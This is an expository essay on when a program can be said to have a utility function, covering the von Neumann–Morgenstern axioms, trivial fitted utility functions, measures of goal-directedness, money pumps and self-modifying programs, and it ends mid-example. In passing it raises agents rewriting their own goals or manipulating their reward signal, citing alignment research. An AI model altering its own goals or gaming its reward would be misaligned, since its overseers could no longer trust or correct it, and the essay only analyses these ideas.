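# Utility functions for self-modifying programs and for programs on random or quantum hardware

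## What it means for a program to have a utility function

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The idea comes from economics and decision theory. Economists use it both to describe choices, by finding numbers that fit what people have chosen, and to state a goal, a quantity that someone wants to maximize. Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted both uses. When outcomes are uncertain, they work with *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

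People new to the field often ask whether every computer program optimises some utility function, and whether the answer is the same for a program that changes its own code or one that runs on a quantum computer, which need not give the same output twice. People who know the subject better disagree. Some say no, because utility functions belong to a certain class of agents that excludes most software. Others say yes but consider the answer uninformative, because one can always contrive a function that fits. Some find expected utility a decent approximation for anything that acts with a purpose, while others think it a distraction that describes real intelligent systems badly. One view of the quantum case is that non-determinism doesn't matter, since somebody has to specify the utility function whether or not the hardware is predictable. Self-modification causes more worry, because a program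 with acceptable goals might rewrite itself to have different ones.

### From actions to lotteries

A program that dispatches parcels, for example, takes actions, such as requesting a weather report or sending a van or a drone, and receives observations, such as the report or a delivery receipt. A program's *history* is the sequence of its actions and observations so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, including histories that never occur. A *stochastic policy* instead gives a probability for each possible next action. Any program that reads inputs and produces outputs carries out some policy, so we learn very little about a program from knowing that it has one.

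In the usual picture, actions result in outcomes, and agents have preferences over outcomes (Poole and Mackworth 2023, *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*). Whoever describes the program chooses how much an *outcome* includes, which can be as little as "the parcel arrived on time" or as much as the whole history from the first action to the last. Often an action does not determine the outcome. The action is then treated as a *lottery*, a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. Sending the parcel by drone, for example, might be the lottery "on time with probability 0.85, lost with probability 0.15".

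Here, a program "prefers" one lottery to another if it picks the first when both are available. This implies nothing about whether the program has wishes or feelings.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that four conditions on preferences over lotteries are enough for a utility function to exist. An agent that meets all four always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, and an agent with such a function meets all four. The conditions are:

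- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

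Suppose the dispatcher prefers "on time" to "late" and "late" to "lost". By continuity, it is indifferent between a certain "late" and some gamble between "on time" and "lost". Suppose that gamble has a 0.8 chance of "on time" and a 0.2 chance of "lost". If "on time" has a utility of 1 and "lost" has a utility of 0, then "late" must have a utility of 0.8, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

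We can use those numbers to compare the two ways of sending a parcel. The van arrives on time with probability 0.5 and is otherwise late. The drone arrives on time with probability 0.85 and otherwise loses the parcel.

- Van: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90
- Drone: 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85

The dispatcher sends the van, although the drone is on time far more often. The independence axiom lets us replace "late" in the van's lottery with the gamble of equal worth. The van is then as good as a 0.9 chance of "on time" and a 0.1 chance of "lost", so we can compare it with the drone by the chance of "on time" alone. In the same way, the general proof replaces every lottery with an equivalent gamble between the best and worst outcomes, then ranks the lotteries by their chance of the best.

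The choice stays the same if we multiply all the utilities by 50 and add 10. "On time" then gets 60, "late" 50 and "lost" 10, and the van still scores higher than the drone, by 55 to 52.5. So the original 0.8 reflects which gambles the dispatcher would accept in place of a late parcel. It does not mean that a late parcel is four-fifths as good as an on-time one.

The same arithmetic covers whole policies. Suppose the day is calm with probability 0.6, and the drone is on time with probability 0.95 in calm air and 0.7 in wind, which averages out at the 0.85 above. Wind makes no difference to the van. Consider the policy "request the report, send the drone if it is calm and the van if it is windy". Its expected utility is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.93, better than always sending the van. In general, with π for a policy, *h* for a complete history and *U* for the utility function:

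EU(π) = Σ P(*h* | π) × U(*h*)

The sum is over all possible histories, and P(*h* | π) is the probability of history *h* when the program follows policy π.

Chance therefore doesn't prevent a program from having a utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern built the theorem for lotteries. Without lotteries, the numbers would only rank the outcomes, and the late parcel could have any value between 0 and 1. Those who call non-determinism irrelevant are right about chance that comes between an action and its result, but chance in the program's own choice of action needs separate treatment.

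Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the probabilities were known, as they are with fair dice, but a real dispatcher would have to estimate them. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from an agent's preferences, which extends the approach to agents that have only their own estimates.

The theorem's conditions apply to a pattern of preferences, not to code, and well-designed software can break them. For example, a parcel dispatcher might always pick the option whose worst possible result is least bad, a familiar rule in cautious engineering. It prefers "on time" to "late". But if an even chance of loss is added to both, the worst result of each is a lost parcel, so the preference disappears, which violates independence. The program also violates continuity, because it ranks any gamble with a risk of loss, however small, below a parcel that is certain to be late.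 No assignment of utilities to "on time", "late" and "lost" makes this program an expected-utility maximiser.

The theorem also covers only one fixed set of preferences. It does not cover preferences that depend on how the agent arrived at a choice or that differ from one choice to the next. This limits how well it applies to programs that rewrite themselves. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that are part of the environment they act on and might alter their own policy or utility function. A proof that some utility function fits such a program today does not show that it will still fit after an edit.

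Another problem in writing a utility function for a very general program is that expected utilities may be undefined. For example, suppose a lottery pays a utility of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each payoff adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total grows without limit. If every second payoff is negative instead, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. De Blanc showed in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) that this problem can affect every option a program has. He considered an agent that interacts repeatedly with an unknown environment and assigns probabilities over a space of hypotheses that includes all computable functions. If utility is unbounded, the expected utility of any policy is undefined. The proof needs some assumptions, one of which de Blanc concedes may be not so plausible. Putting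 an upper and a lower limit on the utilities ensures that every expected utility exists.

### Three senses of "has a utility function"

Much of the disagreement over whether a program has a utility function comes from the word "has", which can refer to what the program does, what its code contains, or what its preferences ought to be like.

As a claim about behaviour, "this program has a utility function" means that the program chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some function, which it need not store anywhere. LessWrong's *Utility Functions*, a reference entry on a discussion site about rationality and AI, includes an argument for using the concept this way. The argument is that as an intelligent system makes exploitable errors less often, it should eventually come close to the guarantees that a utility function brings, though any particular program may never get there.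 Unless the function is restricted, the claim is also very easy to satisfy, since a function that assigns 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else fits any program.

The stronger claim, about code, is that something inside the program computes utilities and the program uses them to choose. For example, a chess program might score each position it could reach and play the move with the best score. A program that instead looked up the same moves in an enormous table would behave identically but contain no scoring function. A program can also contain a utility function and fail to maximise it, because of a bug or because its search stops too early. So neither claim is good evidence for the other unless one has examined the program.

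Machine learning makes the claim about code harder to check. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, treats loss functions, reward functions and value functions as equivalents of utility functions, and calls them a central tool in most current machine learning systems. This is a fair description of how engineers build these systems. But a loss function measures how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones, and the training procedure adjusts the model to lower that loss. The finished model can run without it. Training a program on a reward function therefore does not show that the program contains that function or any other. Something that works like a utility function might still have formed inside the program, spread across many parameters, and reading the source code would not reveal it.

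Another claim is that a program's preferences *ought* to fit a utility function, which is sometimes true by definition. *Utilities and rationality*, a set of university course slides, defines a rational agent as one that chooses actions to maximise its expected utility, given its knowledge. The slides leave the choice of function open, so it might be scientific discovery or the number of one's followers. On that definition, an engineer learns nothing about any actual program from the statement that a rational program maximises expected utility.

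The argument with some force is that a program with circular preferences can be exploited. Suppose a program prefers courier A to courier B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent for each switch to a courier it prefers. It starts with A, pays to move to C, pays again to move to B, and pays a third time to return to A. It is now three cents poorer with the same courier, and whoever collects the cents can repeat the cycle. LessWrong includes the absence of such exploitable preferences in its definition of a utility function, and denies on the same ground that individual humans have coherent utility functions.

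This argument supports transitivity well, but completeness much less. Consider a dispatcher program with two goals, speed and low emissions, that accepts a change of plan only if the new plan is better on both. Given a fast, dirty plan and a slow, clean one, it has no preference between them. It is not indifferent in the theorem's sense either, because making the fast plan slightly faster still does not make the program prefer it. Completeness fails, so no single utility function represents its preferences. Yet nobody can exploit the program through a series of swaps, since every swap it accepts is an improvement on both goals. It may pass up good trades, and a designer might reasonably want to fix that by setting an exchange rate between speed and emissions. That would be the designer's choice, since avoiding exploitation does not require it.

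Eckersley argues from impossibility theorems in ethics that an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a human's, should not have a utility function when objectives are independent and cannot be reduced to one another. This is a claim about what designers should build, so it leaves open whether some utility function would fit the behaviour of the system they did build.

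People easily confuse these claims with each other and with related ones. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates several hypotheses that are often assumed together. One is that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised some utility function. Another is that utility functions are often a useful model of human preferences in safety research. A third is that a given person's values would converge to a utility function after enough time and reflection. Someone could consistently accept the hypothesis about modelling humans and reject the others.

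The claim about behaviour is the first to check, and programs on random or quantum hardware test it further. Self-modification matters for the other two claims because the program can edit any utility function in its code, so its designer needs a standard for which edits it should make and when to trust the resulting program.

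## Checking whether a utility function says anything about a program

The function that gives 1 to whatever a program does and 0 to everything else fits every deterministic program, meaning one that always takes the same action after the same history. Everitt and colleagues give the exact construction: a history scores 1 if its latest action is the one that the program's policy picks, and 0 if it is not. The program then gets the full score at every step just by running. (A program that acts at random has no single action to reward, so it needs separate treatment.)

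Consider a thermostat with two readings, "cold" and "warm", and two actions, "heat" and "off". The ordinary kind heats a cold room and switches off in a warm one. A reversed kind, perhaps the result of a wiring mistake, does the opposite. The construction gives each of them a utility function:

| Reading | Action | Score for the ordinary thermostat | Score for the reversed thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
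| cold | heat | 1 | 0 |
| cold | off | 0 | 1 |
| warm | heat | 0 | 1 |
| warm | off | 1 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues add up the scores with a discount, so that each step counts for a fixed fraction of the step before. Suppose the fraction is 0.9 and the first three readings are cold, cold and warm. The ordinary thermostat heats, heats and switches off, which scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If it had switched off at the second reading, it would have scored 1.81. Over an endless run, the ordinary thermostat scores 10, the maximum possible.

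The reversed thermostat also scores 10 in its own column. It is useless as a thermostat, but it maximises its utility function as well as the ordinary one does. So if we know only that a thermostat maximises some utility function, we don't know what it will do or whether it works.

### The dispute over the construction

In an early version of *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) used the same trick to show that any agent can be rewritten as a maximiser of some utility function over its interaction history. He would have liked to prove that all such maximisers share some characteristic pattern of behaviour, but concluded that they can't, because the class contains every agent.

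Tim Tyler, a frequent participant in online debates about machine intelligence, considered the result more important. He held that any computable agent, including a thermostat or a robot vacuum cleaner, has a utility function. He thought the description was useful because it separates an agent's goal, which stays fixed, from its beliefs, which change with experience. Knowing people's motives helps us predict what they will do, and he saw no reason to treat machines differently.

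Critics call the result the Texas Sharpshooter utility function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. They point out that the supposed maximiser simulates the original program to find its action, labels that action 1, and takes it. Deleting the labelling step would not change the behaviour. Tyler replied that a system which assigns utilities to its actions and takes the highest is a utility maximiser, whatever else goes on inside it.

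Tyler is right about the definition, and the critics are right that the labels add no information, since the table contains only what was already in the program. But the critics go too far in saying that the function can only be calculated in hindsight. Anyone who has the thermostat's code can fill in the table before switching the thermostat on, including rows for readings that never occur. Only someone without the code has to watch the thermostat act before filling in each row.

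One of the critics gave a reason why the comparison with human motives is weaker than it looks. Knowing where a person wants to go helps us predict what they will do, because it rules out most of the enormous number of things they could do. Attributing a goal to a thermostat doesn't help in this way, because a thermostat can do only two things and we already know when it does each.

### Tests for content

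One check is whether the utility function is shorter than the program. The function built from behaviour is never much shorter, because we can recover the policy from it by trying each available action after a given history and seeing which one scores 1. So a short description of the function, plus a few lines of code for the search, would also be a short description of the policy.

For a chess program, the utility function "win = 1, draw = 1/2, loss = 0" fits on one line, while a table of all its moves would be astronomically long. Even a program with no memory and 20 on-off sensors needs a table of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) rows. The one-line function produces moves only when combined with the rules of chess and a search procedure, so their length counts too. Together they are still far shorter than the table of chess moves, and the search procedure also works for other games.

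A utility function can be short and still tell us nothing about a program. The function that gives 0 to every outcome is shorter than almost any program, but no action ever does better than another under it. Every program therefore maximises it, so knowing that a particular program does so rules nothing out.

So we should also choose the function using only some of the observations, then check whether it predicts what the program does in new situations without being changed. Suppose we have watched a thermostat at 15 and 25 degrees. The function "1 for each hour that the room spends between 19 and 21 degrees", combined with a model of how the room warms up, predicts that the thermostat will also heat at 12 degrees. The function built from our observations has no row for 12 degrees, so it gives no prediction there. New situations can also distinguish between functions that fit the old data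 equally well. A heater that has always been on might be maximising warmth or electricity use, and we could find out which by giving it a way to warm the room without electricity.

A harder version of this check changes what the program's actions do. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on an idea from Kenton and colleagues (2023), who count something as an agent if it would adapt its policy once it became aware that its decisions affect the world differently. Suppose we cross a thermostat's wires so that the "heat" signal cools the room. The thermostat cannot process information about the change, so it keeps sending "heat" to a cold room and makes it colder. A planning program with the same temperature goal would swap its signals once it had processed that information. The temperature goal therefore describes the planner well, but it describes the thermostat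 only while the wiring is right. Testers need some care, because a planner might also fail if it never correctly interpreted the message about the wires.

It also matters what the function assigns numbers to. The program in the previous section had circular preferences between three couriers, so no utilities for the couriers fit it. A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. But if we redefine an outcome as "took A when the choice was A or B", and so on, we can give 1 to each choice the program makes and 0 to each alternative. The program then counts as a perfect utility maximiser, even though it still pays a cent at every step round the circle. The original outcomes were more informative because the program's behaviour could show, and did show, that no utilities for them fit.

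Some redescription of outcomes is reasonable. A dispatcher might choose courier A today because it used B yesterday and wants to keep both in business, so an outcome has to include yesterday's choice. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks any limits on redescription should be trivial. On his view, a person with a strange pattern of choices may be maximising expected utility correctly but have an irrational desire, and we should criticise the desire. He also denies that this makes the theory ad hoc, since any systematic model has to specify what counts as an outcome.

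That seems a fair account of what is wrong with a person's choices, but it helps much less with predicting a program, because the more finely we divide outcomes, the less behaviour any utility function rules out. I suggest that a designer decide what counts as an outcome before looking at the program's behaviour. Banning all mention of the program's own actions would be too strict. Everitt and colleagues point out that a goal which takes actions into account can prevent an agent from manipulating its own reward signal, and a designer may want a rule such as "never fly a drone over the school".

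### Measuring goal-directedness

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, combine description and fit in a single calculation. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we can explain a system mechanically, as we do with planets, or by its beliefs and goals, as we do with animals. They call a system a *device* when we describe it directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when we describe it by the function it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent or a device, based only on its behaviour. They illustrate the method with an object that moves around a toy grid world.

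In a simplified example, a robot is in a corridor of nine squares, and in each square it can move left, move right or stay. We see it move right on squares 1 to 3, stay on square 4, and move left on squares 5 to 9. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible mappings from squares to actions. If the robot is a device and all mappings are equally likely, the chance of this exact behaviour is 1 in 19,683. If it is an agent that heads for one of the nine squares, with each target equally likely, the chance is 1 in 9. If we initially thought a device and an agent were equally likely, the odds are now 19,683 ÷ 9 = 2,187 to 1 that it is an agent.

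The two-reading thermostat has four possible mappings, and each suits a goal. Always heating makes the room as hot as possible, never heating keeps it as cold as possible, the ordinary mapping keeps it in the middle, and the reversed one drives it to extremes. By the same calculation, the observed behaviour has a 1 in 4 chance whether the thermostat is a device or an agent with one of those goals. Watching it therefore gives us no evidence about which description is better, which I think is the right answer.

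The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. "Move right below 4 and left above it" is a short rule, and if we considered short rules more likely than long ones, the 2,187 would be much smaller. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, calling the probability subjective and their definition of agency relative.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a program by how well a candidate utility function predicts its actions. For each function, they consider the most random policies that reach given levels of expected utility, and measure how much better the best of these predicts the program's actions than a uniform guess does. In the corridor, a uniform guess gives each action a probability of 1/3. The goal "be on square 4" can predict the robot's actions almost perfectly, an improvement of up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, per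 decision. The function that gives 0 to everything predicts no better than the uniform guess, so it correctly scores zero.

This measure also depends on the choice of outcomes. If the candidate functions may refer to the program's own actions, the function built from behaviour predicts any deterministic program perfectly, so every deterministic program gets the top score. Anyone who reports that a program is highly goal-directed should therefore also report which functions they tried and what those functions could depend on.

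### Does avoiding exploitation require a utility function?

We might hope to show that any sufficiently capable program must maximise expected utility, instead of testing programs one at a time. Bales sets out the usual argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. If an agent does not maximise expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss. Sophisticated systems are unlikely to be exploitable in this way, since it would interfere with acting competently. So they probably maximise expected utility.

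Such a series of trades is a *money pump*. Circular preferences are the easiest to exploit this way, but a program with transitive preferences can still lose money. Suppose a program prefers a certain $100 to an 80% chance of $150, but prefers a 20% chance of $150 to a 25% chance of $100. Many people share both preferences. They violate independence, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each. No utility function fits both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires U($100) > 0.8 × U($150) and the second requires U($100) < 0.8 × U($150).

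Suppose the program now has a ticket with a 25% chance of paying $100, and it learns the outcome in two stages. In the first stage, the ticket has a 75% chance of becoming worthless. Otherwise, it pays $100 in the second stage.

1. Before the first stage, a trader offers to change the prize. If the ticket survives, it will give an 80% chance of $150 instead of a certain $100. Overall this is a 20% chance of $150, which the program prefers, so it pays $1.
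2. If the ticket becomes worthless, the program has lost $1 and the trader stops.
3. If the ticket survives, the program now faces an 80% chance of $150 and would rather have a certain $100. It pays another $1 to change back.

The program ends up with its original ticket but has lost $2 if the ticket paid out and $1 if it didn't. It would have been better off in both cases had it refused to trade.

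The pump only works on a program that doesn't plan. A program that looked ahead would see that it was going to change back, and could decline the first trade, though it would then miss the gamble it preferred at the start. Or it could make the first trade, stick to its plan, and refuse the second. Either way, it would keep its odd preferences and avoid a certain loss.

Rohin Shah made a more general objection in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). If utility can depend on the whole history, every pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function, even that of a robot that only twitches. The program in the example loses dollars, but we can write a utility function over histories that gives its trades the highest score. To call the trades a loss, we must assume that money matters to the program's goals. Defenders of the argument can reply that money and other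 resources are useful for almost any goal, so they will usually matter to a capable program. That may well be true, but it is an assumption about the goals of capable programs and doesn't follow from the theorem.

Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), argues that the theorems people usually cite do not prove what they are cited for, because they assume completeness. The dispatcher, for example, has no preference between a fast plan that takes 2 hours and emits 5 kg of carbon dioxide and a clean plan that takes 6 hours and emits 1 kg. If it picks at random whenever it has no preference, instead of keeping the plan it has, it might swap the fast plan for the clean one and then swap the clean one for a third plan that takes 3 hours and emits 5 kg. The third plan is slower than the original and no cleaner. The dispatcher can avoid this loss by following Thornley's rule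 of never choosing an option that is worse than one it turned down earlier. It can still make the first swap, but it must refuse the second.

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) had already described how such a program might be organised, as a committee in which each member has a utility function and can veto any change that lowers its own utility. In the dispatcher, one member's function would rank outcomes by speed and another's by emissions. The committee as a whole has no single utility function, and the state it settles in depends on the state it started in.

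A committee like this can waste opportunities, however. Suppose the dispatcher emits an extra 4 kg to save an hour on its rural route, but won't emit an extra 1 kg to save an hour on its city route. Reversing both choices would save the same hour and emit 3 kg less. *A fungibility theorem*, a post on LessWrong, generalises this to a program that chooses a single policy for its whole life at the start. If the program can randomise between policies, any policy that cannot be improved on one value without a loss on another maximises some weighted sum of the values. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that committee members often gain by committing to a deal in advance, and that these deals push the program towards complete preferences.

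But a weighted sum that fits one policy may not fit the procedure that produced it. In the discussion under *A fungibility theorem*, a commenter pointed out that we might need different weights to describe the same decision procedure if we gave it different starting beliefs. So a procedure can waste nothing, whatever its starting beliefs, and still not maximise one fixed function. Bales concludes that the exploitation argument fails. I think it still gives us reason to expect that a capable program won't waste resources we know it cares about, but that is much weaker than knowing its utility function.

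### Whether anyone could compute the function

Even if a utility function exists, there may be no way to calculate it. This can happen only when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, as with delivery times. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, asks when an algorithm can work out the utilities from the preferences. The classical proof shows that each option has an equally good gamble, but it doesn't give a way to find that gamble's probabilities.

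Lopez-Wild's answer relies on *simple* gambles, which have finitely many outcomes and fractions as probabilities. Suppose that for any simple gamble, one algorithm can list everything the agent strictly prefers to it, and another can list everything the agent likes strictly less. If the preferences also meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, then there is a computable utility function, one whose values an algorithm can approximate as closely as we like.

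The "late" parcel from the previous section, with its utility of 0.8, shows roughly how this is possible. Its utility starts out somewhere between 0 and 1. We run two searches side by side, one to confirm that "late" is better than a 1/3 chance of "on time" (and otherwise "lost"), and the other to confirm that it is worse than a 2/3 chance. At least one of these must be true, so at least one search finishes, and we can cut a third off the range. After 12 rounds the range is narrower than 0.01. We never have to confirm that two options are exactly equally good, which could take forever.

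Lopez-Wild shows the converse, that a computable utility function gives preferences of this kind, if the set of outcomes is *computably compact*, a technical condition that makes the set manageable for an algorithm. Whether the converse holds without that condition is an open question. The theorem also assumes complete preferences and doesn't guarantee that the calculation will be fast. It can be used to turn suitable preferences into numbers, but not to determine whether a given program has such preferences.

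Even if we can compute the utility of each history, the expected utility may not be computable, or may not exist. De Blanc proved this for unbounded utility functions, as we saw in the previous section. His proof finds possible environments in which utility grows faster than probability shrinks. The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a computable function bounds these probabilities from below. But the largest number that a program of a given length can output exceeds any computable function of that length infinitely often. Some environments use such programs to produce utilities so large that infinitely many of these environments each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum doesn't converge.

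De Blanc suggests that his most questionable assumption is that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, as if people cared about their perceptions of their families rather than the families themselves. The function built from behaviour avoids the problem of divergent expected utility because its discounted total is bounded. It therefore passes every test of computability when the program is computable, which is another reason not to treat computability as a sign that a utility function is informative about the program.

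In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski questions whether a utility function should have to score complete histories. In his example, you get 10 if you ever press a button and −10 if you never do. Once you press it, the score is known to be 10. But after a million days without a press, you might still press it tomorrow. No algorithm that examines finitely many days can identify the history in which the button is never pressed, so this simple utility function is not computable.

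Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It assigns values directly to events, such as "the button is pressed eventually", without first assigning them to complete worlds. If two events can't both happen, the value of "one or the other" must be the average of their values, weighted by how likely each is given that one of them happens.

For the button, the agent only needs a probability *p* that it will eventually press. The value of its situation is then 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*). Suppose it starts by assigning probability 1/2 to never pressing, 1/4 to pressing on day one, 1/8 to pressing on day two, and so on. Then *p* is 1/2 at the start, 1/3 after one day without a press, and 1/5 after two. The value falls from 0 to about −3.3 and then to −6. Pressing now is worth 10, so the agent presses. It can do all of this without a program that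 scores complete histories, in which case searching its code for one would fail.

Demski concedes that, under this approach, if there were some benefit in waiting, an agent could put off pressing the button forever while coherently believing that it would press it one day. A reviewer of the post doubted that we need uncomputable utility functions, and found a case in which valuing events doesn't help. Suppose someone chooses a program at random, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. We can calculate the chance of a press on any particular day, but the chance that the button is ever pressed is the chance that a random program halts, which no algorithm can compute to arbitrary precision.

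## Describing a program that rewrites itself

The checks in the previous section compare a utility function with a program's policy, so they assume that the program has only one policy. This is true even of a program that rewrites its own code. A policy gives an action for every possible history, so a single policy can include a rule such as "use the drone until it has lost three parcels, then use the van". Rewriting code is one way to carry out a policy like that, and a fixed rule could produce the same behaviour.

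### Code as data

Most computers keep a program's code in the same memory as its data. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out and goes on to the next. Some instructions change numbers in memory, and a program can use them to change the numbers that make up its own code. The next time the processor reaches that part of the code, it fetches the new version, but the way the processor works stays the same.

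Consider a program that reads inputs of 0 or 1 and gives an output after each one:

1. Read the next input.
2. If it is 1, add 1 to the counter.
3. If the counter has reached 3, overwrite the constant in line 4 with 1.
4. Output the constant 0.
5. Go back to line 1.

If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. After the third input of 1, the program has replaced line 4 with "output the constant 1". Yet a fixed rule gives the program's output for every series of inputs. The output is 1 if the history contains at least three inputs of 1, and 0 otherwise. A programmer could also get this behaviour without self-modification by replacing lines 3 and 4 with "output 1 if the counter is at least 3, and 0 if not".

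The counter and the constant are both numbers in memory that change while the program runs. Nobody thinks the program becomes a different one each time the counter goes up. The constant differs from the counter only because the processor reads it as part of an instruction.

The same reasoning works for any deterministic program. Let *m* be everything in the computer's memory, including the code, and let *F* stand for what the processor does between receiving an observation *o* and producing the next action *a*. By then the memory may have changed to *m*′:

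F(*m*, *o*) = (*a*, *m*′)

The starting memory and the first observation determine the first action and the new memory. The new memory and the second observation determine the second action, and so on. So *F* and the starting memory give an action for every possible history, which makes them a policy. A rewrite changes *m* but not *F*, and the argument holds even if the code in *m*′ differs from the code in *m*.

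Updates from outside fit into this scheme if they arrive as observations. Suppose a program installs any update that carries its owner's signature. Its single policy, "act as the latest signed update specifies", covers every update the owner could send, but knowing this policy barely helps us predict what the program will be doing next year. The utility function built from behaviour exists for this program too, but it is no more informative than the policy.

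Programs that learn are a more common case. Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, estimates how good each action is in each situation and adjusts the estimates as results come in. Everitt and colleagues point out that a Q-learning program follows a single policy even though its map from situations to actions changes.

For example, suppose a learning dispatcher rates the drone at 0.95 and the van at 0.9, and always uses whichever has the higher rating. After each delivery, it moves the rating of the vehicle it used a tenth of the way towards the result, which is 1 for "on time" and 0 for "lost". If the drone loses its first parcel, its rating falls to 0.855 and the dispatcher switches to the van. The map from situations to actions has changed from "send the drone" to "send the van". But from the first day, the program's policy specified "send the van" for the history in which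 the drone loses its first parcel.

To study rewrites, Everitt and colleagues still describe them separately. In their model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the name of the policy it will use next. The name could be the text of a program. They need names because no agent could have a separate action for installing every possible policy. If an agent can install *n* policies, each choice leads to a different history. A policy can respond to each history in at least two ways, so there are at least 2ⁿ policies. Since 2ⁿ is always more than *n*, even when *n* is infinite, there are some policies that the agent cannot install. The fixed-policy description still applies to this model, because the first policy, the policies it leads to and the rule for moving between them together form one function from histories to actions in the world.

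### Machines that can and cannot edit their programs

One early result seems to contradict this. Elgot and Robinson (1982), in *Random-Access Stored-Program Machines, an Approach to Programming Languages*, first published in 1964, introduced an abstract computer that keeps its program in memory. They proved that, for one class of instructions (roughly, those that each involve only a fixed, finite part of the memory), programs are strictly more powerful if they can change the memory addresses in their own instructions.

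Suppose a program has to add up a list of numbers in memory, with one number in each *register*, or numbered storage location. If the program has 50 instructions and each can name one register, it can read at most 50 numbers. A program that edits itself can change "add register 100" to "add register 101" and run the same instruction again, so a few instructions can add up a list of any length.

*Indirect addressing* achieves the same result. The machine has an instruction such as "add the register whose number is in register 7", and the program works through the list by changing the number in register 7, which is ordinary data, without changing its code. So Elgot and Robinson's theorem shows that self-editing can make up for a missing instruction, but it gives no example of behaviour that would be impossible for a fixed program on a machine that has the instruction.

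*Time Bounded Random Access Machines* (Cook and Reckhow, 1973) compares two abstract computers. One has a fixed program and indirect addressing. The other keeps its program in memory and has no indirect addressing, so its programs must modify themselves to reach an unlimited number of registers. Cook and Reckhow proved that if either machine can decide whether a string of symbols belongs to a given set within some time limit, the other can do it within a constant multiple of that limit, provided the limit allows at least as many steps as the string has symbols.

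The proof has two parts:

- To imitate the self-editing machine, the fixed machine runs an interpreter. It copies the other machine's program into an array, then repeatedly looks up the next instruction in the array and carries it out. If the instruction edits the program, the interpreter changes a number in the array. The interpreter's own code never changes.
- To imitate the fixed machine, the self-editing machine replaces each instruction with a sequence of at most six of its own. For indirect addressing, the sequence calculates the address, writes it into a later instruction and then runs that instruction.

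The theorem is about programs that answer yes or no and then stop, while a dispatcher keeps reading inputs and acting. The interpreter still gives the right outputs for a program that never stops, because it works one instruction at a time. But the equivalence doesn't cover timing, so if a program has deadlines, its effects in the world may differ even when its outputs are the same. For example, an interpreter that is 20 times slower would turn a 10-millisecond response into a 200-millisecond one, which could make a drone crash.

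A year earlier, in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, Reiter (1972) had taken it as obvious that self-modification can't enlarge the class of computable functions. He studied how it affects a program's flow of control, and gave a method for turning a self-modifying flowchart into an ordinary one. The method makes a separate copy of each box for each version of the code in which the program can reach that box.

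Our program with the constant needs two copies, one with "output 0" in line 4 and the other with "output 1". An arrow from the first copy to the second replaces the editing instruction. A flowchart with ten editable boxes, each with two versions, might need 1,024 copies. An ordinary program can avoid this growth by keeping ten switches in memory and testing them when needed.

The method fails for programs that can grow without limit. In Reiter's example, a program starts with one instruction, "do A", and adds another copy of it each time a test succeeds. When the test fails, the program runs all the copies and stops. If the test succeeds five times and then fails, the program does A six times. No flowchart with a fixed number of boxes can do this for every possible number of successes, because it cannot store the count. A fixed program with a counter can, so a policy can still describe what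 growing code does.

Removing the self-modification from a program is also useful in practice, for example with malware, which often modifies itself to hide its real code from virus scanners. This raises the question of whether the program's meaning lies in the disguised code or the hidden code. *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs* gives a formal account of how such programs run and shows how to convert them into programs that don't modify themselves. The conversion preserves what the program does. A policy describes exactly that, so we can use one to discuss the malware without choosing between the two versions of its code.

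### What a single policy leaves open

A program can have a single policy and still make inconsistent choices. Suppose a program prefers apples to pears before noon and pears to apples from noon on, and will pay half a coin for each swap. It starts the day with a pear and 10 coins. At 9 a.m. it swaps the pear for an apple, and at noon it swaps the apple for a pear. It ends up with a pear again, but only 9 coins.

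The program's policy is easy to write down: "before noon, swap a pear for an apple; from noon onwards, swap an apple for a pear". But suppose we look for a utility function that depends only on the fruit and coins the program holds, and read each trade as a choice between the holdings before and after it. The trades then require:

- Morning: U(apple, 9.5 coins) > U(pear, 10 coins)
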